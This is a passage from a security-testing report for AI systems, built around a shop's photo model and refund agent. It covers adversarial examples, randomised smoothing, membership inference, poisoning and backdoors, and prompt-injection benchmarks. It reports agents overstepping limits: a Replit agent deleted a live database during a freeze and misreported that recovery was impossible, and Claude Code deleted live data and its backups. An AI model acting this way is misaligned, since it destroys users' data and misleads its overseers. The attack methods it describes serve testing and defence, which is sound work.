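Defended models usually do worse than undefended ones on ordinary pictures, but the size of the loss depends on the comparison. The best undefended model on CIFAR-10 scores 99.5 per cent, and Bunzel finds that defended models score 12 points lower on average. Part of that gap comes from the defended models' older or weaker network designs. When Bunzel compares each model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the average loss is 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.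 No defended model beat its undefended counterpart by more than 0.4 points.

About half of these matches are approximate. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14 points, but that average covers just ten models.

The leaderboard also shows that the best defended models now lose less accuracy on clean pictures. A 2023 entry with the same network design as the undefended model in the table scores 93.69 per cent on clean pictures, 1.1 points below the undefended model, and 63.89 per cent under attack. A 2024 entry with that design scores 92.16 per cent on clean pictures, 2.6 points below, and 67.73 per cent under attack. Both trained on millions of synthetic pictures that the undefended model didn't have, which may hide some of the accuracy lost to the defence.

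Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off is inevitable. Hamin and others call it inherent, and Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and others that reaches the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues cite Yang and others, who argue that better training could avoid it. The benchmark results can't settle this, because a loss in every model so far doesn't prove that a better method is impossible. But a buyer choosing among existing models still faces the trade-off.

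Whether a defence is worth the lost accuracy on ordinary photos depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a defended model's accuracy is 8 percentage points lower than an undefended model's on ordinary photos and 60 points higher on attacked ones. If all errors are equally harmful, the defended model is better only when attacks make up more than 8/(8 + 60), or about 12 per cent, of photos. If an error on an attacked photo is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to 8/(8 + 600), or 1.3 per cent. Even if the shop doesn't know its attack rate, it can probably judge whether the rate is nearer to one photo in ten or one in a thousand.

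### Certified robustness

Attacked accuracy is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, since a better search might find more errors. A *certificate* gives a lower limit by proving that no change within a certain distance can alter the label. On CIFAR-10, one older model on the leaderboard has an attacked accuracy of 32.64 per cent and a provable accuracy of 32.24 per cent, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between the two. But it gets only 44.73 per cent of ordinary pictures right.

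Randomised smoothing can certify much larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of a picture, have the network label each copy, and take the most common label as the answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, no change smaller than

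R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With noise of 0.5 and a p of 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The formula works because a small change to the picture shifts its noisy copies only slightly. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the picture moves by a distance d, the top label's probability can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. In the example, a change of 0.3 leaves the label with at least Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or 75 per cent of the noisy copies. At 0.64, the guaranteed share falls to 50 per cent and another label could win. The proof holds whatever the network's design.

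Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the tester estimates a lower bound from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and allowed a 0.1 per cent chance of error. To establish a lower bound of 0.9 at that error rate, about 90,300 copies must get the same label. With 1,000 copies, about 930 must get the same label.

The method certified correct labels for 49 per cent of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier that got 67 per cent right without an attack. At a radius of 3, these figures fell to 12 and 44 per cent. The tests used 500 pictures, so the 95 per cent interval for the 49 per cent figure is about 45 to 53 per cent.

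More noise gives larger certified radii but hides more of the picture. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) reduce this problem by choosing the noise level separately for each picture. They also certify that choice, because an attacker might try to change it, and use the smaller of the two radii. At radii between 0.5 and 1, their method certified 15.6 to 20 per cent more CIFAR-10 pictures than earlier ways of varying the noise. It took about 60 per cent more computing than standard smoothing.

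### What the certificate leaves out

Like other guarantees of this kind, a radius of 0.64 covers only tiny changes to a large photograph. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers have extended smoothing to other distances and to geometric changes, but that the technique was designed for classifiers. It doesn't certify that a customer-service agent will write a correct reply or pay the right refund.

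The certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, so the shop must use that vote in service. If it runs the original network instead to save money, the guarantee does not apply. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card, but labelling a picture with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) presents a method that certifies nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing.

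Each certificate also covers only one picture. A certified accuracy of 49 per cent estimates the share of future pictures that would qualify, but any particular new picture may not.

Hu and colleagues, who offer a rival method, object that even a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate is too high when security must be absolute. That could matter for a railway, but for the shop it would mean at most about 10 false certificates in 10,000 on average, a minor problem compared with the photos that get no certificate.

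An attacker can also exploit the vote by making the smoothed classifier decline to answer, which it does when no label has a clear lead. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change within the certified radius can cause this by bringing the vote close to a tie. If the shop sends declined photos to staff, the fraudster gets no refund but can still overload them with work. Even without an attack, the classifier declined to label 12 per cent of ImageNet pictures when it used 100 copies of each, and 1 per cent when it used 10,000.

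### Robustness or security

Adversarial examples can be considered a robustness problem because the model's response is at fault. Nobody has broken into the system, and a person looking at the altered photo would still give the right answer. Poretschkin and colleagues say that adversarial examples generally reveal weaknesses in the model that matter even when nobody is attacking. A smudge on a camera lens is unlikely to match a fraudster's pattern, but either can cause errors in a model that relies on faint textures instead of the scratch itself.

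Adversarial robustness can be classed as security because the worst-case input wouldn't exist without an attacker. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, separates inherent risks, such as errors and software flaws, from deliberate actions by motivated adversaries. Wang and colleagues report that the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 defines adversarial robustness as a kind of robustness but treats it as a security concern, while it treats robustness to accidental damage as a safety concern.

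European law hasn't settled whether "robustness" covers deliberate attacks either. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) separates two duties in Article 15 of the AI Act. Paragraph 4 covers robustness to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity, including adversarial examples and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), discussing the same article, uses "robustness" to mean a system's ability to keep working when people deliberately try to subvert its safeguards. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticizes the Act for leaving the practical details to standards, and recommends stating both what must be robust and what it must be robust to, the second of which would prevent most of the confusion.

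Classifying adversarial examples as a robustness problem rather than a security problem makes the model's developer the natural tester, because the developer has the weights and can retrain the model. The tester chooses a sample of pictures and a limit on how far each can be altered, searches for adversarial examples within that limit, and compares the result with a threshold. The tester then repeats the test only when somebody changes the model.

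If worst-case inputs are a security problem, the tester should be independent of the developer and start from the threat model. The attacker in that model may crop the photo, borrow someone else's or attack another part of the system, so testing only changes within a fixed distance of the original input is too narrow. The test has no natural end, so the tester stops when the agreed attempts or the money run out, and has to start again when someone publishes a better attack. For example, the score of the model with the neural ODE block fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent under a better attack, although nobody had changed the model.

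Under this report's working rule, a fraudster's altered photo is a security failure, so the shop should make its security tester responsible for the result and for deciding when to retest. The shop should still require the developer to supply the white-box figures, which help it choose between models and notice when an update has made one worse.

These tests can't show that the shop is safe. Suppose its photo model matched the best CIFAR-10 result, 73.71 per cent accuracy under attack, and a fraudster who knew everything about the model altered five unrelated photos. The model would have about a 22 per cent chance (0.7371⁵) of labelling all five correctly. The shop's threshold allows no unauthorised refund in 500 attempts, so a "scratched" label shouldn't be enough to trigger a refund.

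## What must be protected in each part of an AI system

A fraudster who can't fool the photo model may go after the refund tool's password, the returns policy or the logs instead. To work out what needs protecting, the tester can ask what the shop would lose if the wrong person saw each component, if somebody or something changed it, or if it was missing when needed. These questions cover confidentiality, integrity and availability, respectively. In this table, *memory* means notes that the agent keeps between conversations, and *credentials* means the passwords and keys it uses to access its tools.

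| Component | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A contractor copies the old customer chats used to tune the agent | A fraudster plants fake chats in which staff refund without a return | The chats disappear, so engineers can't retune the agent for a new policy |
| Model weights | Someone gets a customer's phone number out of the tuned model | Someone swaps in a version that approves any refund containing a code word | The supplier withdraws the model in the week of a sale |
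| System prompt | A customer learns that the agent never queries refunds below £20 | An employee deletes the line that requires an order lookup | A faulty update leaves the prompt blank, so the agent has no refund rules |
| Document store and memory | The agent quotes a staff note about suspected fraudsters | A customer gets the agent to note that his account always receives full refunds | The returns policy won't open, so every refund goes to staff |
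| Tools and credentials | The refund tool's password appears in a reply | Someone changes the refund tool to pay a different bank card | The password expires overnight and no refunds go out |
| Outputs and logs | The agent sends one customer another's address | An intruder deletes the records of 12 refunds | Staff can't open the logs when a customer disputes a payment |
| Computing capacity | Another tenant of the same server reads messages left in its memory | A faulty chip garbles a sum and the agent pays £72 instead of £27 | Long, pointless requests use up the month's budget |

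The shop can use its severity classes to decide which of these 21 losses to test first. Disclosing an address is a critical failure, whereas a missing policy file is a nuisance as long as staff can take over. If the shop rents the model, the supplier controls the weights and the computing capacity, so the shop can't check those rows itself and has to ask for evidence and put its requirements in the contract.

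The system prompt is probably the hardest component to keep secret, because every customer can talk to the model that reads it. The shop should assume that customers will see the prompt, and keep passwords and payment limits elsewhere.

### How this differs from ordinary software

Many of these losses could happen to any online shop. NIST's *AI Research* page says that AI systems share many risks with other software, but that existing frameworks can't comprehensively address several kinds of attack on machine learning. Much of the difference comes from what the weights contain, how language models read text and how much they cost to run.

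A model's weights can retain parts of its training data, whereas an ordinary refund program contains only rules and reveals nothing about any customer if stolen. Hamin and others describe attacks that extract training text, as well as *membership inference* attacks, which reveal only whether a particular record was in the training data. Even that can be damaging if, for example, the data came from patients with a rare disease.

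One efficient method of membership inference uses the model's *loss* on a record, a number that is lower when the model predicts the record better. Training lowers the loss on training records, so the attacker guesses that a record was used in training if its loss is below the average for training records. If that average is 2.0 and the model's loss on a customer's complaint about a medical product is 1.4, the attacker would guess that the shop trained the model on the complaint. The guess could be wrong because some records are easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on them, so later methods adjust the cut-off for each record.

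*Differential privacy* limits what an attacker can learn this way. Engineers usually add random noise during training, so that no single record has much influence on the model. In its pure form, the method guarantees for every record and every possible result that

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

and that the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller ε gives more privacy. An attacker who starts with even odds on whether the shop used a record can never become more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) sure. That limit is about 52 per cent when ε is 0.1 and 73 per cent when ε is 1.

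The US Census Bureau used an ε of 19.61 for its 2020 release, which puts the limit so close to 100 per cent that the formula alone guarantees almost no protection. Hamin and others explain that organisations often choose large values of ε because small ones make the results less useful. The real protection may be better than this worst-case formula suggests, but it is difficult to estimate.

Deleting the old chats doesn't remove them from the weights. The most reliable fix is to retrain the model without them. Methods that adjust the existing weights take less compute but give weaker guarantees. The shop can avoid the problem by never training on customers' chats and letting the agent look up what it needs.

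Language models also receive instructions and data in the same stream of text. Hamin and others compare this to the flaw behind *SQL injection*, an attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the website runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the customer's text to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, so a sentence in a delivery note can work as an instruction. Checking that nobody has tampered with the note doesn't help, because it contains exactly what the customer wrote. The shop therefore has to control who can edit its policy documents and limit what the agent can do after reading text from customers.

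Attackers can also interrupt the service by running up the cost of the model. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 ordinary requests a month at 2p each, for a total of £200, and has set a monthly spending limit of £400. A message that makes the agent read dozens of documents and write at length might cost 50p. If the attacker in the threat model used all 500 attempts on such messages, the attack would cost £250 and leave £150 for customers' requests, so the agent would stop about a week before the end of the month. The shop could raise the limit, but it would then pay for the attack. Hamin and others call this an *energy-latency attack* and note that the attacker only needs to be able to send queries.

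### Attacks by aim

NIST AI 100-2, the 2025 edition of the taxonomy by Hamin and others, classifies attacks partly by what the attacker is trying to achieve. It gives three aims for attacks on predictive AI, such as the shop's photo model, and adds a fourth for generative AI, such as the refund agent. A delivery note with planted instructions could serve any of them:

| Aim | What the attacker wants | What the planted note asks for |
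|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | To stop others from getting timely service | Endless repeated order lookups |
| Integrity violation | To make the system work against its purpose and for the attacker | A refund that the shop doesn't owe |
| Privacy compromise | To obtain restricted information from the system | Another customer's address |
| Misuse enablement | To get around the owner's restrictions on how people use the system | A scam message to send to strangers |

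The taxonomy lists prompt injection under all four aims, so a tester who reports that an agent "resisted prompt injection" needs to say which outcomes they tested for. For example, an agent that refuses every injected request for money may still reveal an address.

Security specialists normally say "confidentiality" where the taxonomy says "privacy". Hamin and others explain that researchers in this field use "privacy" for the secrecy of both the model and any personal data it might expose. The shop should still record the two separately, because stolen weights mainly harm the company that owns the model, while a leaked phone number harms a customer.

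Attackers can also pursue these aims by *poisoning* the system's training data, either before it goes into service or while it is still learning. In several large campaigns, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter, which kept learning from new mail. The shop would run a similar risk if its agent learned from customers' ratings. Some public datasets of web pages used to train models are only lists of addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its pages before a developer downloads them. The dataset's publisher can include a *cryptographic hash* of each page, a short code that changes if the content does, so that developers can detect replaced pages.

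The taxonomy excludes attacks on the underlying computers, which it leaves to ordinary cybersecurity, and flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. According to NIST, the November 2026 draft of the next edition has a separate index of attacks on agents.

### Whether misuse fits the three classic aims

A customer could persuade the refund agent to write a convincing fake text message from a courier, asking for £1.99 to release a parcel, and then send it to thousands of strangers. The customer would have used the shop's agent to commit fraud without stealing the shop's data, altering its records or blocking its service.

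This is a loss of integrity under a broad definition, because the agent has worked against its purpose and produced what the attacker wanted. The taxonomy defines an integrity violation broadly enough to include this, so the fourth aim isn't strictly necessary. The courier message isn't a loss of integrity if the term means only that data stay unaltered, as in the TAID Working Group's definition.

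The better argument for making misuse prevention a separate aim is that misuse has different victims. Confidentiality, integrity and availability mostly protect the shop and its customers, but the courier message harms people who may never have heard of the shop. The shop might never find out, because its accounts would still balance and its customers would have no reason to complain. Its threat model also omits this misuse, because it assumes an attacker who wants only refunds and personal data. An agent could withstand all 500 attempts and still write scam messages for anyone who asked.

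Hamin and others define the fourth aim, misuse enablement, as getting around technical restrictions that the system's owner has imposed. If the shop never restricted what the agent may write, the customer had nothing to get around, so the definition doesn't cover the misuse, even though the strangers lose the same money. The shop therefore has to decide which uses to forbid before a tester can look for ways around the ban. For a refund agent, the list of forbidden uses can be short, because the agent only needs to write to the customer and staff.

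### Disclosure and destruction

"Data loss" can mean disclosure or destruction. *Disclosure* is a loss of confidentiality, because the wrong people have the data. The owner still has the records but can't get the copies back. *Destruction* is a loss of availability, and also of integrity if nobody authorised the deletion, but a good backup can restore the records.

Protecting data against loss can increase the risk of a leak. Suppose each copy of the shop's order database has a 5 per cent chance of being destroyed in a year and a 1 per cent chance of leaking, independently of the other copies. If the shop keeps three copies instead of one, the chance of losing every copy falls from 5 per cent to 0.0125 per cent, but the chance of at least one leak rises from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. Encrypting the backups reduces the harm from a leak, provided the shop stores the key elsewhere and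 doesn't lose it.

Both kinds of loss can happen without an attacker. An agent can disclose a neighbour's address by accident, or destroy records while trying to do its job.

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a test by the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when the agent was supposed to leave live systems alone. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he tried anyway and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

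Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". Lemkin also reported that the agent had created a 4,000-record database of fictional people, which would be a loss of integrity without an attacker. The agent wrote that it had panicked, but this is poor evidence of the cause.

The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. The Register reports that Lemkin complained Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. Masad announced better restoration tools, a planning-only mode for the agent, and automatic separation of live and development databases. Separation is the most dependable way to prevent another deletion, since an agent can't delete a database it can't reach. Similarly, the shop should give the refund agent permission to read orders and request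 refunds, but not to delete anything.

Backups are little help if the agent can delete them too. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes how the coding agent Claude Code ran commands that deleted a live system and its backups while Alexey Grigorev, founder of DataTalks.Club, was using it to move a website to a new server. The figure of 1 in 8,000 for losing all three copies assumed that they fail independently. If the agent's credentials allow it to delete all three, one mistake can destroy them all, so the shop should keep at least one backup that the agent can't delete.

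Neither case was a security failure under the working rule, because nobody chose an input to cause harm. The Replit agent's deletion does fit what NIST, NSA and CISA call a control incident, because nobody had directed the agent to break the freeze.

### ISO/IEC 27090 and NIST's overlays

ISO/IEC 27090 (ISO/IEC, 2026), published on 14 October, is an international standard for organisations of any size that develop or use AI. It covers how to detect and mitigate security threats specific to AI systems throughout a system's life. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a summary and commentary on a specialist website, the standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including poisoning, evasion (misleading a model with crafted inputs), membership inference, model theft and prompt injection. It has about a page on each. It also has an annex that links attacks to assets and stages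 of the life cycle, which could help the shop check its component table.

ISO/IEC 27090 leaves much to ordinary information security. ISO's abstract calls established cybersecurity practices essential. ISO27001security comments that the standard largely disregards bugs, power problems and insiders, and that it deals with threats to the system's owner rather than to third parties. A shop that relied on the standard alone could therefore prepare well for prompt injection and still be unprepared for a deletion like Replit's or for the courier scam.

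NIST is taking a different approach, based on SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security and privacy controls. An *overlay* selects controls from this catalogue and adapts them to a particular use. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists planned overlays for five uses: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, and people may still know it as COSAiS, its old abbreviation. At that point, the page had a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026, but no draft overlay.

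NIST is behind schedule. It originally aimed to issue a public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but in its outline, NIST (2026), it moved the target to that year's third quarter, which ended in June 2026. It still intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. It plans to cover predictive AI first and agents in the last volume, so the shop will probably get guidance on its photo model well before it gets any on its refund agent.

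NIST's overlays will also assume that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme that includes the *moderate baseline*, a standard set of SP 800-53 controls for systems whose compromise could do serious harm. The outline's incomplete list of extra controls includes separate test environments, similar to the separation Replit introduced. It includes nothing specifically for backups, which are part of the baseline. A small shop that has never adopted the baseline could therefore apply every control in the overlay and still have no backup of its orders.

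The overlays focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so misuse doesn't have an obvious place in them. A separate NIST draft, AI 800-1, covers how to manage the risk that people will misuse powerful general-purpose models. NIST (2025) suggests that linking the draft to the SP 800-53 controls could help AI developers. A shop that rents a model isn't the main audience for that work, so it will have to write its own rule against courier scams.

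## Testing confidentiality, integrity and availability

The component table lists 21 losses to test for. Each test needs a safe way to cause the loss and a measure of how often it happens. The shop should run these tests on a copy of the system, with invented customers and a refund tool that moves no money, because a successful attack on the live agent would cause a real loss.

### Memorised training data

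If the shop tunes a model on old customer chats, a tester can check whether the model has memorised them by planting records that exist nowhere else. The tester invents 100 customers, so that a leak harms nobody, and gives each a random six-digit account code. The tester then adds 50 of their records, chosen at random, to the training data. After training, the tester prompts the model with the beginning of each record and lets it continue. The chance of guessing a six-digit code is one in a million, so even one correct code among the 50 planted records is almost conclusive evidence of memorisation.

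A model can retain something about a record without reproducing it. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can rank all million codes from most to least likely and find the position of the real one. For the 50 customers left out of training, only about one code in 100 should rank in the top 1 per cent. If 20 of the 50 planted codes rank that high, the model has learned something about those customers. Models memorise repeated text more easily, so the tester should plant some records once and others ten times.

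The tester can also try to extract real chats. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes a two-step test. The researchers gave a model the beginnings of 1,000 training passages and, for each, kept the continuation the model rated most likely. They then scored each continuation to predict whether it was real training text. The second step matters because an attacker who can't tell real phone numbers from invented ones gains much less. The shop has the original chats, so its tester can count the correct continuations directly.

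### Membership inference

Membership inference, which shows only whether a record was in the training data, needs a more careful measure. Here are two tests, each tried on equal numbers of members (records used in training) and non-members:

| | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Overall accuracy | Chance that a flagged record is a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad test | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
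| Narrow test | 5% | 0.1% | 52% | 98% |

If half the records are members, a record flagged by the narrow test has a 0.05/(0.05 + 0.001), or 98 per cent, chance of being a member, even though the test's overall accuracy is barely better than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. An attacker who wants to prove that one customer complained about a medical product would much prefer the narrow test. If only one record in 100 is a member, a flag from the narrow test is right about a third of the time, and a flag from the broad test about 1.5 per cent of the time.

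Researchers therefore report the share of members flagged at a fixed, low rate of false accusations. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses rates of 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent, and describes this measure as critical where false accusations have serious consequences. Measuring reliably at the lowest rate takes a lot of data. On the smallest dataset in *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), a limit of 0.1 per cent would allow only about five false accusations, so few that the true rate could easily be double or half that limit. The study reports results at 10 and 1 per cent instead.

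The same two shares can test a supplier's claim about differential privacy. Pure differential privacy guarantees that a test can flag members at most e^ε times as often as non-members. The narrow test flags them 50 times as often, so ε must be at least ln(50), or about 3.9. If the supplier promised an ε of 1, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance, either the promise is false or the test contains a mistake.

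A common mistake in these tests is to take members and non-members from different sources or periods, which lets a method separate the two groups without learning anything about the model. If all the members are chats from 2024 and all the non-members are from 2026, for example, a mention of a product released in 2026 identifies a chat as a non-member. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) cites work in which "blind" methods that never used the model did far better than published attacks on the same benchmarks. To avoid this problem, Wang, Wang and colleagues use models whose developers have published both the training data and copies of the model saved during training. Text that the model read just before a copy was saved can serve as members, and text it read just after can serve as non-members, because both come from the same source. They built such tests from models with 70 million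 to 7 billion parameters.

The shop can do this more simply by holding back a random half of its chats before tuning. A supplier's report that "membership inference failed" has little value unless it explains how the tester chose the non-members and gives the share of members correctly flagged when few non-members are wrongly flagged.

### Disclosure across accounts

An agent can reveal a customer's address even if no model was trained on it, because the agent can look it up. To test this, the tester creates two accounts, puts a unique invented address in each, and tries to get one account's address while signed in to the other. The test should start with the lookup tool alone. If the tool returns only orders that belong to the signed-in account, and a programmer has confirmed this in the code, no wording in the chat can make it return anyone else's. If the tool instead returns whatever order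 the agent requests, the tester has to try many conversations and can never be sure that none will reveal the address.

The tester then searches for the invented address in everything the agent produces, including the notes it keeps between conversations, its logs and its requests to other software. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let planted text make the assistant send out private data without any action by the user. A tester who read only the on-screen replies could miss such a leak.

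A disclosure test should also measure whether the replies are useful, because an agent can avoid disclosing anything by saying nothing. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model for home computers, describes Meta's use of two benchmarks that measure both. PrivacyLens has 493 situations in which an assistant has read private information and must write a message. It counts the messages that reveal any private item, but only among those that score at least 2 out of 3 for helpfulness. CIMemories gives a model more than 100 facts about each invented person. It measures how often the model reveals facts that don't belong in a message and how often it includes the ones that do.

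The PrivacyLens measure is sensible for comparing models, but it ignores disclosures in unhelpful messages. If the refund agent reveals a neighbour's address while failing to answer a question about a parcel, the neighbour is as exposed as if the answer had been helpful. The shop should therefore count every disclosure and report helpfulness separately.

### Model copying

An attacker can send a model many inputs, record its answers and train a copy on them. Testers usually measure how often the copy agrees with the original on new inputs, for a given number of queries. They need a baseline for comparison, since an easy task may produce high agreement anyway. Suppose an ordinary public model agrees with the shop's photo model on 88 per cent of new pictures. A copy trained on 500 of the shop's answers agrees on 90 per cent, and one trained on 10,000 agrees on 96 per cent. The attacker in the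 threat model is limited to 500 queries and so gains 2 percentage points over the public model, while an attacker who could make 10,000 queries without being stopped would gain 8.

The shop can then check whether its software detects an account that sends hundreds of photos. The shop should also measure how many of the altered photos that fool the copy also fool the original, because a fraudster may want the copy only to practice on. The supplier has to run the same test on the refund agent's model.

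### Poisoned data and tampered models

Hamin and others distinguish poisoning that damages a model's overall performance from *targeted* poisoning, which affects a few chosen cases, and *backdoor* poisoning, which activates when an input contains a trigger. The ordinary reliability test may catch the first kind but will almost certainly miss a backdoor, because a model that approves every refund request containing a particular code word will behave normally on 400 random requests if none contains it.

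Nobody can try every possible code word, so the tester examines how bad data could get in. The tester secretly adds 60 fake chats to the training data and counts how many the shop's checks remove. If the checks catch 48, the detection rate is 80 per cent, with an interval of 68 to 88. The tester then trains two disposable copies of the model, one on clean data and one on data that includes the 12 remaining fakes, and sends both 100 requests containing the code word. If the clean copy pays no unauthorised refunds and the other pays 30, the checks aren't good enough, even though they caught most of the fakes.

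If a model arrives as a file, the shop can compare the file's cryptographic hash with the one the supplier published. The tester changes one byte in a spare copy and confirms that the software refuses to load it. They should also confirm that it refuses an old version of the model, since an attacker might bring back a version with a known weakness. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the supplier released, so this check can't detect a model that was poisoned before its release.

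A shop that rents its model can't check a hash and may not know which model is answering. Anthropic explains in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that when a safety filter blocks a request to the model, an older model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. In one outside security test, this happened in 23 per cent of runs overall and about half of the coding runs. Anthropic does this openly and for safety, but a buyer may unknowingly test two models instead of one. The shop should record which model produced each answer and ask its supplier to announce changes to the arrangement.

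### How a benchmark scores prompt injection

AgentDojo, a public benchmark from 2024, tests whether an agent does its job and whether it obeys planted instructions. It combines 97 ordinary tasks with 35 malicious ones to make 949 cases. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that 560 of these cases involve office work, 144 banking, 140 travel and 105 the messaging service Slack. An overall average therefore mostly reflects office work, and a shop whose agent pays refunds should look at the banking cases separately.

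In each case, the agent comes across the malicious instruction while doing the ordinary task, for example in the text that a tool returns. Software then checks the resulting accounts, files and messages and the record of tool calls, so nobody has to judge the agent's wording. The benchmark reports the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes during an attack, and the *attack success rate*, which is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's task.

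The last two figures can overlap, because an agent can help the customer and the attacker in the same conversation. Suppose the shop runs 200 cases of its own:

| | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completed the customer's task | 150 | 10 |
| Agent didn't complete it | 36 | 4 |

The agent completes 80 per cent of tasks under attack, and the attack success rate is 7 per cent. In 75 per cent of cases, it does what the shop wants, which is to help the customer and ignore the attacker. The first two figures are consistent with anything from 73 to 80 per cent, so the shop should ask how many cases fall into each of the four combinations of task completed or not and attack successful or not.

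A low attack success rate may only mean that the agent does very little. In the tests for *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero with its default prompt. But the researchers read the transcripts and found that the agent often put off financial actions because the request lacked details. They switched to a prompt that told it to act without asking for clarification. They also calculated a second, looser success rate that included failed attempts at the harmful action. The shop should count failed attempts too, because an agent that tries to pay a fraudster may fail only because it gets the account number wrong.

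A defence can lower both the success rate of attacks and the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with and without PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions. A fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time without the filter and never with it. But the filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when not under attack, from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. Attacks that adapted to the defence then succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time, more often than the fixed attacks had against the undefended agent. Someone who saw only the filter's result against the fixed attacks would have missed both the drop in completed tasks and the agent's vulnerability to adaptive attacks.

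The study also found that agents were generally easier to mislead when the user left more for them to decide. In banking tasks with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time when the user left the action most open and 13.9 per cent when the user specified everything. "Please sort out my order" is probably riskier for the refund agent than "please refund £27 for the shirt", so the test needs many vague requests.

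Where an agent reads planted text can matter more than which model it runs on. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, gave 13 models identical text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description, which the model reads before deciding what to use. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the text 8.8 per cent of the time when it was in the output and 74.6 per cent when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rate was 54.9 per cent in the output and 6.8 per cent in the description. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 swapped order in the ranking between the two locations.

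These two models are extreme cases. For the median model, testing only tool outputs understated the worse of the two risks by 1.4 percentage points. Customers can't edit the refund tool's description, so the delivery notes and the chat are the right places to test for the attacker in the shop's threat model. But if the shop installs another company's tool, that company controls the description, so the shop needs a second test.

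### Figures for 2026 models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs public competitions in which people try to plant instructions that mislead AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for testing AI, describe one such competition. Gray Swan's benchmark reuses 1,804 of the attacks, chosen because they worked on several models, in 37 scenarios. Anthropic's system card gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts:

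| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts, and most others had rates between 24 and 53 per cent. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the Claude models ran with their blocking filters on, and other companies' models may not have had similar protection.

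Even the same model's score can change. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts when Opus 5 came out. The later system card gives 4.8 per cent. Anthropic had meanwhile added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and begun to include answers from fallback models. A supplier who quotes a score should therefore give the benchmark version.

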